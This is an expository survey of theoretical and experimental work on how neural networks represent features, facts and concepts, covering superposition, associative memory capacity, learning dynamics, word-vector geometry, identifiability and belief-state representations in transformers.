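Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs linearly readable. A probe could therefore detect "dog and grass" in an untrained layer, or in a trained network that never uses the combination.

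Small errors in reading features can grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct these errors, and show that a deep network of width d can then emulate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5. They need each feature's reading to be close to 0 or 1. If a flat boundary merely separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't, inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, and one further layer may be unable to compute an AND. Their results cover only yes-or-no features, and they leave open whether most features in real networks are sparse.

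### Facts as associations

A prompt such as "the capital of France is" doesn't contain the answer, so a network that completes it correctly must have stored the fact in its weights. The simplest model of such storage is the linear associative memory, which Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace back to work by Kohonen and others in 1972. Each fact i has a key vector v_i, which stands for the question, and an answer vector u_i. The weight matrix is a sum of outer products:

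W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_n v_nᵀ

The outer product u_i v_iᵀ is a d × d table whose entry in row r and column c is entry r of u_i times entry c of v_i. Multiplying W by the key of fact i gives

W v_i = u_i (v_i · v_i) + Σ_{j≠i} u_j (v_j · v_i)

If the keys have length 1, the first term is the correct answer. The rest is crosstalk from the other facts. Perpendicular keys would eliminate the crosstalk, but only d facts would fit.

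With random keys and answers, the correct answer scores about 1, while each wrong answer has a random score of typical size √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2n ln n)/d. In a matrix with d = 1,000 and 10,000 facts, the typical wrong score is 0.1 and the largest is about 0.43, so the correct answer scores highest. With 50,000 facts, the largest wrong score is about 1.04, so a wrong answer often scores higher than the correct one.

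Setting the largest wrong score equal to 1 gives d² = 2n ln n. Barnfield and colleagues prove that this threshold is exact for large random memories. Some matrix W retrieves every fact when d² is above 2n ln n, and no matrix does when d² is below it. For d = 1,000 the limit is about 46,500 facts, or roughly one for every 21 weights. Their conjectured correction for finite sizes would raise it to about 67,000. They also prove that the plain sum of outer products works when d² is more than 8n ln n, which allows about 13,200 facts for the same d. They get closer to the limit by using a small part of the matrix to repair the facts that the plain sum gets wrong.

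The logarithm comes from requiring the correct answer to score higher than every other answer. If it only has to rank in the top 1 per cent, their formula allows about 0.12d² facts, or 123,000 for d = 1,000, with a vanishing fraction of failures. Such a memory could still be useful if later layers narrow down the candidates.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) extends the idea to networks with nonlinear layers. It proves that a network with one hidden layer of m neurons between d-dimensional keys and answers can store about md associations, up to logarithmic factors. The hidden layer in effect raises the dot products between keys to a power, which shrinks crosstalk much more than the signal. For example, cubing reduces 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves 1 unchanged.

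They then consider prompts that contain a subject ("France"), a relation ("capital") and irrelevant words. In their construction, a one-layer transformer picks out the subject and relation using attention, the mechanism that combines information from different words. It can store the answers either in the attention weights or in the layer of neurons that follows. It answers every prompt correctly once either of these has roughly as many weights as there are facts, given further conditions on the sizes of its parts. An information-theoretic lower bound shows that no method could do much better, because storing n independent facts with M possible answers each takes n log₂ M bits. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that the number of facts transformers can memorise grows roughly in proportion to their number of parameters.

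### Whether training finds these solutions

Most of these theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent reaches them. The plain sum of outer products is the easiest to reach. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single gradient step produces it if the loss only rewards a high score for each correct answer. They also prove that a simplified transformer learns all its facts under gradient descent, and that it can go through a stage in which its answer depends on the relation but not the subject, so that a question about France's capital gets the capital of a random country. This proof assumes that every word's direction is perpendicular to all the others, so it does not show that training finds the compact storage that the capacity theorems describe.

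Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, address this gap with random directions and a limited number of training examples. Their transformer must find one marked word in a sequence and give the answer that goes with it. They analyse three gradient steps, so the result concerns only the start of training. For short sequences, the network achieves nearly optimal storage with nearly the minimum amount of data, but long sequences require more dimensions or more examples. When the random weights of the hidden layer are the main source of noise, the guarantee requires N·d·√m to grow in proportion to V·L², where N is the number of examples, d the dimension, m the number of hidden neurons, V the vocabulary size and L the sequence length. Doubling the length then takes four times as many examples if the network stays the same size.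 Packing words into fewer dimensions makes the task harder to learn, so a network may store much less than its capacity allows.

The capacity results for facts also assume that the vectors for different words are random and unrelated. In a trained network, the directions for "dog" and "wolf" are probably related, because the two words appear in similar contexts. Capacity theorems bound how many directions a layer can use but do not predict which will be close together.

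## Deriving representations from the statistics of the data

Several theories try to calculate from the training data which things a network will represent as similar, such as a canary and a salmon, and which it will represent as very different.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a deep linear network that receives an item, such as a canary, and must list its properties. It has two weight matrices and no nonlinear function between them, so its prediction is

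ŷ = W₂W₁x

The network is linear, so a single matrix could compute the same function as its two matrices. Training is still nonlinear, because how fast each matrix changes during training depends on the size of the other.

The data enter the theory as a table of correlations between items and properties. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the table as a sum of modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties and has a strength s. For example, one mode might separate animals from plants and pair this with the difference between moving and having roots. Saxe and colleagues showed that if the initial weights are small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each mode independently. After t passes through the data, the mode's strength in the network is

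a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is its initial strength, and τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero, climbs quickly and levels off at s. It reaches the halfway point at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

so doubling a mode's strength roughly halves the time the network takes to learn it.

Suppose the data describe a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and salmon move, while the oak and rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. With a₀ = 0.001 and time in units of τ (rescaled for the number of items), the theory gives:

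| Mode | Strength | Half learned, two matrices | Half learned, one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Bird or fish | 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Tree or flower | 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The network learns the difference between animals and plants before the difference between birds and fish because the broader distinction accounts for more of the variation in the data. This order also depends on depth, since a network with one matrix learns every mode at the same rate.

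The theory also predicts specific mistakes. While the network treats the salmon as an animal but does not yet separate fish from birds, it partly predicts that the salmon can fly. In this example, the prediction rises to about 0.38 before falling back to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones.

In noisy data, the network may not learn a weak category at all. Saxe and colleagues derive a threshold that depends on how many items and properties the category covers. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties is just large enough to stand out among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties.

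The solution determines the hidden representation only up to a rotation, so it predicts the distances between items but not the activity of individual units. In a plain hierarchy the broadest categories always have the strongest modes, which the network learns first, whereas people often learn the name "bird" before "animal". Saxe and colleagues can reproduce this only by assuming that categories at the middle level are negatively similar to each other.

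### Word vectors from co-occurrence counts

Ordinary text contains no table of items and properties, but it does show which words appear near each other. The word2vec algorithm gives each word a vector and trains the dot products to be high for words that occur together and low for random pairs. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with a polynomial approximation and chose weights that stop frequent pairs from dominating. Training then amounts to making the dot product of words i and j match

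M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words together and P_i P_j is what it would be if they were independent. The entry is 1 for words that meet three times as often as chance and −2 for words that never meet.

Vectors with d dimensions learn the d strongest modes of this table one after another, along S-shaped curves like those of Saxe and colleagues. One can therefore calculate the final vectors from word counts, up to a rotation, without training. On Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the simplified model completed 65.1 per cent of a standard set of analogies, against 68.0 per cent for word2vec. An older approach, which fits the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j) instead, completed only 8.4 per cent. That logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never appear together, so the fit wastes capacity on rare pairs.

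The strongest modes correspond to recognisable topics, such as people's names, government and geography. By about the hundredth mode, the words nearest to the mode have no obvious theme. The theory assumes small initial weights and a single vector per word, whereas word2vec uses two. For random initial weights, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation that they think could become a full proof.

An abstract concept such as gender usually involves many modes rather than one. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", for example, combines a few strong modes with many weak ones that act as noise. As a model learns more modes, the direction such word pairs share first becomes clearer and then noisier.

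*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why the shared direction exists. In its model, each word has yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, which determine how often it occurs with other words. If each attribute contributes separately to the co-occurrence table, each word's vector is a sum with one term per attribute. Subtracting "man" from "king" or "woman" from "queen" then leaves only the royal term.

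### Circles, curves and maps

Not every concept is a yes-or-no attribute. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, consider months, years and places. They found that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March are related in much the same way as June and August. A table with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its modes. If x is a month's position in the year, scaled to run from −1 to 1, its vector is proportional to

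(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the later ones add ripples. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance on a scale σ, the amplitudes for a large number of evenly spaced words are

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

With σ = 1, the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first. So the theory predicts the circle and the size of its ripples from one fitted number.

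Years have a beginning and an end, so their vectors form an open curve. By the same reasoning, the vectors for places form curved sheets. A linear probe can recover a date or a latitude because a weighted sum of a few slow waves is a good approximation to a straight line.

Karkada and colleagues deleted the 144 entries in the Wikipedia table that record how often months occur together, and vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The circle survives because many other words are associated with a season. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August". The seasonal modes grow stronger with the number of such words, so deleting these entries hardly affects them. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, while number words were not. The theory correctly predicts the effects of these changes to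 the data, which is better evidence for it than a resemblance between two plots.

The proofs cover models that give each word one fixed vector. The predicted shapes also appear in large language models, but those models adjust a word's representation to its context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. The theory does not explain how this adjustment happens. The 2026 paper also does not explain hierarchies, which *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses.

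### Why predicting the next word might favour straight lines

A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x) and has a vector g(y) for each possible next token y (a word or part of a word). The probability of y is proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)), so the log odds between two tokens are a dot product:

ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) applies this equation to a model where every token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts. Suppose the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the odds of "man" against "woman" in every text that leaves gender open. Then the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" has the same dot product with each text's vector as the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so the two differences must be identical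 in the space those text vectors span. Jiang and colleagues accept that this condition is too strict for real language. History books, for instance, mention far more kings than queens.

The second argument concerns texts that determine the concept's value, in this case male or female. After "Her husband, the", the probability of "queen" should be close to 0, so the log odds of "king" against "queen" should be very large. As gradient descent keeps increasing these log odds without limit, the direction of g(king) − g(queen) converges to the one that best separates male contexts from female ones. If the separation problem is the same for every pair of words, the differences for all pairs end up with the same direction.

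The theorem is set up so that the same problem applies to every pair. It covers a single concept and training on only two context vectors, one for each value of the concept, which leaves the pairs little room to differ. In a real model's training data, though, "king" and "man" appear in different texts. Simulations of the fuller problem with three to seven concepts still gave average cosine similarities above 0.97 (1 means parallel). In the language model LLaMA-2, differences between French and Spanish sentences aligned best with the matching differences between words, but much less closely than in the simulations.

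*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) connects next-token training to Saxe and colleagues' modes. In its account, concepts emerge as the main components of the training statistics. The training objective also affects which components matter. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a heuristic argument that a model trained on next-token prediction should use some of its directions for style, because a passage and its continuation share an author's wording and style.

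### When a network recovers the hidden causes

A photograph depends on hidden causes such as an object's size and position. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a trained network must recover these causes up to a simple transformation, here a linear map.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove such a theorem for classifiers. They describe the causes of each photograph by a vector z of length 1. Each class c has a typical vector v_c, and the photographs in that class have causes scattered around it with probability proportional to e^(κ v_c·z). If the classes are equally common, the true log odds of "dog" against "cat" are

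κ (v_dog − v_cat) · z

The classifier computes (w_dog − w_cat) · f(x), where f(x) is its last hidden layer and each w is a weight vector. At the lowest possible loss, these two expressions are equal for every pair of classes. With enough different classes, solving these equations gives f(x) as a linear function of z.

The result depends mainly on the assumption about how the causes are distributed, which makes the true log odds linear in the causes. The network's activations are then linear in them too. If we described the same photographs by a curved function of z, the classifier would be just as good, but its activations would no longer be linear in the new causes. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that activations are linear in the causes people care about.

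For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive a similar result for discrete concepts. The representation of a text is approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket lists the log probability of every combination of concepts c given the text, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The error vanishes if the text and its next token almost determine the concepts and if, by two further conditions, changing the token hardly changes their probabilities. But the entries of A come from exactly those changes in probability. When they are small, A is small too, so a small error may still be large compared with the signal.

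*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) compares two models and makes no claim about hidden causes. If two models give identical next-token probabilities, have the same number of dimensions and use all of them, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Without the last two conditions, only the parts that affect the predictions have to match in this way.

The conditions behind these theorems differ a good deal in how realistic they are:

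| Condition | In practice |
|---|---|
| The network reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data | Fails, since training data are finite and training stops early |
| The input determines its hidden causes | Often fails, as when one object hides another or a sentence leaves the speaker's intent unclear. Liu and colleagues allow small failures |
| The causes cluster around class vectors in the assumed way | Unknown for photographs |
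| The classes or tokens are varied enough | Plausible with a large vocabulary, but a two-class classifier fixes only one direction |
| The layer has as many dimensions as there are causes | Unlikely if the network uses superposition |

Simulations give some idea of how much each failure matters. Reizinger and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial data and measured how much of the variation in the causes a linear map could recover. It recovered 99.8 per cent with five causes, 97.2 with ten and 82.1 with twenty, although the data met the theorem's assumptions in all three cases. With five causes in much tighter clusters, recovery fell to 65.5 per cent. Changing the shape of the clusters made almost no difference in one case and lowered recovery to about 85 per cent in another. Recovery can therefore remain high when the data violate the theorem's assumptions. It can also be poor when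 the data meet them, presumably because training does not reach the optimum.

In classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, linear probes could predict most of the properties that human annotators had labelled. This is weaker support because the labelled properties are probably not the true causes. Probes could also predict some of them, such as brightness, from untrained networks.

A linear map can still mix causes such as size and position. Separating them requires a further assumption, like the sparsity that Klindt and colleagues rely on.

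### Belief states

The last prediction comes from the theory of optimal forecasting. Suppose a process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who knows the rule but not the current position in the cycle can update the probability of each position after every digit. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

| Digits so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
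|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In general, if η is the list of current probabilities and T^(x) is a table giving the probability of each move between hidden states while emitting x, then

η_new = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) 1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

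*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a transformer trained on such sequences will represent these belief states in its activations, and that a linear map plus a constant can recover them. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The process determines which points occur, and for some processes they form a fractal. The theory therefore predicts a detailed shape before training, and Shai and colleagues found such shapes in small transformers.

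It also predicts that the network will store more information than it needs to predict the next digit. In the first, third and fourth rows of the table, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is 0 with probability 1/2, 1/4 and 1 respectively. A network that merged these rows would lose information it needs one step later. The final layer only has to predict the next digit, so the network may drop the distinction there, and the full geometry may be spread over earlier layers.

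Optimal forecasting determines what information a predictor needs, but not how a network must encode it. A transformer has access to all the earlier digits at every step, so it could recompute what it needs without storing a belief state. The idea that the network encodes belief states linearly is an additional hypothesis, which Shai and colleagues call natural but do not derive.

Shai and colleagues' account also conflicts with the theorem for language models. They expect the representation to be linear in the probabilities themselves, while in Liu and colleagues' formula it is linear in their logarithms. As a belief goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, its probability rises by 0.4 and then by 0.09, but its log odds rise by 2.2 and then by 2.4. If beliefs vary continuously, one layer cannot fit both accounts exactly, although both could be good approximations over a limited range. Measuring how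 far apart very confident beliefs are in the final layer would help decide between them.

### Do the pieces add up to a theory?

The results for deep linear networks, word vectors and calendar months come close to a single theory, because in each case training picks out the strongest modes of a table of correlations calculated from the data. The identifiability theorems and the belief-state prediction describe an ideal network after training but don't explain how training produces it.

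The shared mechanism has limits. A deep linear network can learn only linear functions of its input, so it cannot compute the parity of ten digits. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) tries to overcome this limit by treating a network with ReLUs as a set of linear modules. The word-vector theory uses only counts of word pairs, which are the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

The data and objective do not always determine a network's representations. Simon and colleagues describe two ways in which a very wide network can train, depending on the scale of its initial weights and outputs. In the "rich" regime, its activations adapt to the structure of the data. In the "lazy" regime, each weight barely moves and the activations stay close to their random starting values, yet the network can still fit its training examples. A theory of representations therefore has to include how the network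 is initialized, and Saxe and colleagues' results depend on their assumption that the initial weights are small.

Simon and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, is emerging. They offer five kinds of evidence: exactly solvable networks, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, methods for separating out the effects of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across different systems. The theory would describe averages and broad regularities rather than individual weights. They want it to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions, and cover training, hidden representations and final weights together.

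The word-vector results meet the first two of these demands within their domain, but nothing yet meets the third. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each solvable model of nonlinear networks captures only part of the behaviour and that there is no unified framework yet. Their title is a forecast, and the progress from a dataset of four living things to the vocabulary of Wikipedia makes it a reasonable one. But most of what a language model does depends on combining words in context, and there is no equivalent of the co-occurrence table for calculating those representations in advance.

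## Experiments on small networks with known structure

The capacity theorems don't show whether training packs extra features into a layer, and the predictions of the theories based on data are hard to check on ordinary text. Experiments on small networks with artificial data help with both problems.

### When training packs features together

Elhage and colleagues looked for superposition in one of the simplest networks that could show it. Its input x is a list of n numbers, and each number counts as one feature. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

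h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and b is a list of biases. Each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. In a network that tells dog breeds apart, for example, floppy ears would have a high importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When every feature was always active, the two most important ones had perpendicular directions and the other three had none. At 80 per cent sparsity, four features had directions, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, the directions of all five formed a pentagon. A version without the ReLU represents only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

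In a pentagon, the network needs biases as well as the ReLU to remove all the interference. Suppose all five directions have length 1 and one feature is at full strength. That feature reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones, but the correct reading then drops to 0.69. Increasing the length to 1.2 and changing the bias to −0.45 restores it to 1, but a feature at half strength then reads 0.28 instead of 0.5.

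The case of two features in one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Let p be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose both features have an importance of 1. If the network drops one feature and always guesses its average, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it gives the two features opposite directions, with biases of zero, it makes errors only when both are active. Each reconstruction is then too low by the smaller of the two strengths, and the expected loss is p²/3.

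| Probability that a feature is active | Loss from dropping one feature | Loss from packing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The two losses are equal when p is about 0.57, and the better solution changes abruptly at that point. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, it changes at 0.16. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found the same kind of sharp boundary as in their calculated losses.

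They then gave 400 equally important features to a network with 30 dimensions. As sparsity rose, the number of dimensions per feature fell unevenly, tending to stick at certain values such as one half, where features form opposite pairs. They suspect that this geometry is partly peculiar to their model. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, later found some mathematical support for the polygons within the same model. They derived a formula for the loss and found that, with two hidden dimensions, regular polygons are points where the gradient of the loss is zero.

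These experiments show that gradient descent can produce superposition. They are less informative about how much superposition to expect in other networks, because the features are independent and the network's only task is to copy its input.

### A hand-built network and a trained one

Another approach is to design a mechanism by hand and then test whether training produces it. In one such experiment, the network receives a first name and a last name from a list of eight famous athletes and must classify whether they belong to the same person. For example, it should accept "Babe Ruth" and reject "Peyton Ruth".

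The hand-built solution uses six neurons and gives each athlete a different three-digit binary code. For each digit, one neuron covers the four athletes with a 1 in that position and another covers the four with a 0. A neuron fires only if it covers both the first name and the last name, so the number of neurons that fire equals the number of digits on which the two names' codes agree. All three digits agree only if both names belong to the same athlete, so the network accepts the pair if the total exceeds 2.5. This is computation in superposition, since every neuron helps to recognise four athletes. The same design would need only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

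In a trained network with six neurons, a couple of neurons worked roughly as this design describes, but others formed pairs that used a method the designers had not anticipated. Each first name has its own score, and the matching last name has the opposite score. For example, "Babe" might be +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" is +2 and "Manning" −2. A correct pair adds up to 0, and any other pair gives a nonzero sum, which one of the two neurons detects as evidence against a match.

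Two neurons are enough to do this for any number of athletes, as long as no two athletes share a name. But each name needs its own weights, and all the scores must differ, so 8-bit weights could distinguish at most 256 athletes. Two-neuron networks learned the method reliably when their initial scores were negative. From other starting points, training needed extra help to avoid getting stuck.

The first method also produces a pattern of active neurons that identifies the athlete, which later layers could use to look up a sport, while the second produces only a decision. Even a complete description of this simple task was therefore not enough to predict how a trained network would solve it.

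### Recovering planted AND and OR rules

The corresponding test for interactions is to plant a rule and see whether the extraction method recovers it. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren and colleagues began with 100 functions such as

x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆

Each function had ten variables with values of 0 or 1, and between 10 and 100 terms. For each input that triggered m of the planted terms, the researchers compared the sets of variables in those terms with the sets that had the m largest AND effects. The score was the number of sets in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Their method averaged 1.00, while the Shapley interaction index, an older measure from game theory, averaged 0.61.

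The perfect score was guaranteed because these functions are already sums of ANDs, and only one set of AND effects can match all the masked outputs. The dividend formula therefore has to return the terms that Ren and colleagues put in. The result confirms that their code works but provides no evidence about neural networks.

Their test on trained networks is more useful. They wrote ten rules of the following kind:

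(x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0) or (x₂ > 0 and x₃ > 0 and x₄ > 0) or (x₃ > 0 and x₅ > 0)

For each rule, Ren and colleagues labelled 100,000 inputs of eight random numbers and trained two five-layer networks, one with connections that skip layers. The extracted interactions scored 0.97 and 0.98, against 0.87 and 0.90 for the Shapley interaction index. They point out that a network may not learn exactly the planted rule, which could explain why the scores fell short of 1. But the experiment cannot show whether the network learned the wrong rule or the method extracted the wrong interactions. Setting the weights by hand to implement the rule would remove this ambiguity.

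The test is also easier than it looks. Ren and colleagues count a pattern as present only if all its variables are above 0.5. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, about 80 per cent contain none of the three patterns in the rule above. Almost nine in ten of the rest contain exactly one, and for those the method only has to rank one set first.

Inputs that contain all three patterns would be a harder test. If masking a variable makes its condition false, a network that follows the rule strictly has seven AND effects of equal size on these inputs, three for the planted patterns and four that correct for their overlaps. Choosing the "three largest" would then be arbitrary. Allowing OR interactions would not obviously help, because the rule is an OR of whole patterns and the method's ORs join single variables.

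A method can get a perfect score on a parity rule even when the effect it ranks first gives the wrong outputs. Suppose the planted rule outputs 1 when an odd number of three variables are visible and 0 otherwise. The AND effects are 1 for each single variable, −2 for each pair and 4 for all three. The only planted set contains all three variables and has the largest effect, so the method scores 1.00. But an analyst who kept only that effect would predict an output of 4 for the intact input and 0 with one variable visible, when the real output is 1 in both cases. A test for parity-like rules therefore has to compare outputs as well as lists of sets.

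OR interactions do help with the smallest parity. For two variables,

x₁ XOR x₂ = (x₁ OR x₂) − x₁x₂

The absolute effects in this description total 2, compared with 4 in the version that uses only ANDs, so it would give a lower value of the objective that Li and Zhang minimise. It also matches the ordinary definition of XOR as "one or the other, but not both".

Noughts and crosses has a less artificial rule, which is that a player wins by filling one of eight lines. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang trained networks to classify finished boards. They show interactions from boards won along the middle row or the right-hand column, but they do not measure how closely the interactions match the eight lines.

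They also created data in which a network should not find stable patterns. In a dataset for predicting location from wifi signal strength, they gave some of the examples random labels or added noise to the inputs. As the corruption increased, fewer interactions recurred from one input to the next, and those that did were less consistent in whether they raised or lowered the score. In another experiment, they coloured birds blue and backgrounds red, so that networks could rely on colour alone. In networks trained on these pictures, interactions among several image regions made up a smaller share of the total interaction strength than in networks trained on the original pictures.

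These results are better evidence for the method than the perfect scores. The effects add up to the output in all of these networks, so the mathematics does not guarantee that interactions will recur or agree in direction. Both depended on what the network could learn from the data.

The group that developed the method ran all these tests. Independent tests with planted rules are rare, although they would take few resources.

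### Looking for a predicted fractal

The belief-state theory makes an unusually detailed prediction about activations, so a small network can test it severely. Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. They trained a transformer to predict the next letter. For every possible input sequence, they then calculated the correct belief state b, a list of three probabilities, and recorded the 64 activations a in the final layer. Linear regression found the W and c that gave the best fit to

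b ≈ Wa + c

When they plotted the fitted values in a triangle, the points formed the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 input variables can find patterns by chance, so they ran several controls. The fit was poor early in training and improved gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce the shape. The fit was about as good when they trained the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. They also shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the target fractal the same but broke its link with the activations. The regression then placed every input at the centre of the triangle.

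The fractal is weaker evidence than it seems for the theory's claim that networks store more than they need for the next prediction. In Mess3, the probabilities of the three possible next letters are enough to work out the belief state, so a network that represented only those probabilities could also produce the fractal.

Shai and colleagues tested this part with a second process, which emits two random bits followed by their XOR. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next bit. The distances between belief states in the regression's output agreed closely with the true distances (R² = 0.95) and much less well with the differences in next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31). The regression fit well when it used the activations of all the layers together, but not when it used any single layer.

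The good fit in this second test shows that the layers together distinguish the 36 belief states, but it is poor evidence that they arrange those states in the predicted shape. With more than 35 activations, a linear map can usually send 36 distinct activation patterns to any 36 targets. Shuffling the targets and repeating the regression would show how much of the fit is automatic. Mess3 largely avoids this problem because it has far more belief states than the layer has activations.

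The task also doesn't require a linear representation, since Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the XOR process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. They did not test whether the networks update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines the mechanism and interprets attention as moving information within the triangle, so that the geometry builds up layer by layer.

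### Longer training and several processes at once

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues. The prediction error and the linear regression error both fell roughly as power laws. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the regression error eventually began to rise and then appeared to level off, whereas more training should always bring a network closer to the ideal belief states if it is converging on them.

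Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network converges on something close to the ideal but passes closer to the ideal on the way. For example, suppose that a representation after n units of training is the number 1/√n, which tends to 0, and that the ideal value is 0.1. The squared error is 0.81 at n = 1 and falls to 0 at n = 100, then rises towards 0.01. This account is plausible because a transformer of finite size cannot compute these belief states exactly. Farrugia-Roberts devised it after seeing the error rise and used it to predict the plateau before it appeared. However, a simple version does not match the measured curve, and the evidence for the rise in error comes from one network.

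In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and combined their outputs into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the data indicated that a token had five parts. A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states, but 5 × 2 = 10 to track each process separately.

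In the trained transformer, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, whereas tracking all the combinations would have taken 135. Linear regression also recovered the predicted shape for each of the five processes. The main experiments used layers with 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, so they could not show whether the network would use the smaller representation when the full one fit. Larger networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, which largely answers this objection.

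Shai and colleagues then added dependencies between the processes that made separate tracking inaccurate. Networks still learned to track the processes separately first and added dimensions later, which the researchers attribute to a general bias towards splitting the world into parts. The output layer may partly explain this behaviour. If the five processes are independent, the log probability of a token is the sum of five log probabilities, one for each process. A final layer that computes log probabilities as weighted sums can use five separate representations directly. Training networks with a different kind of output on the same data could test whether they would split the processes as readily.

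### How many bits of fact fit in a parameter

Artificial facts let experimenters measure how much a network stores, because they know exactly how much information the data contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, which amount to about 48 bits per person. They calculated the amount stored from the probabilities the networks gave to the correct details. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 10 million parameters could store the details of roughly 400,000 people.

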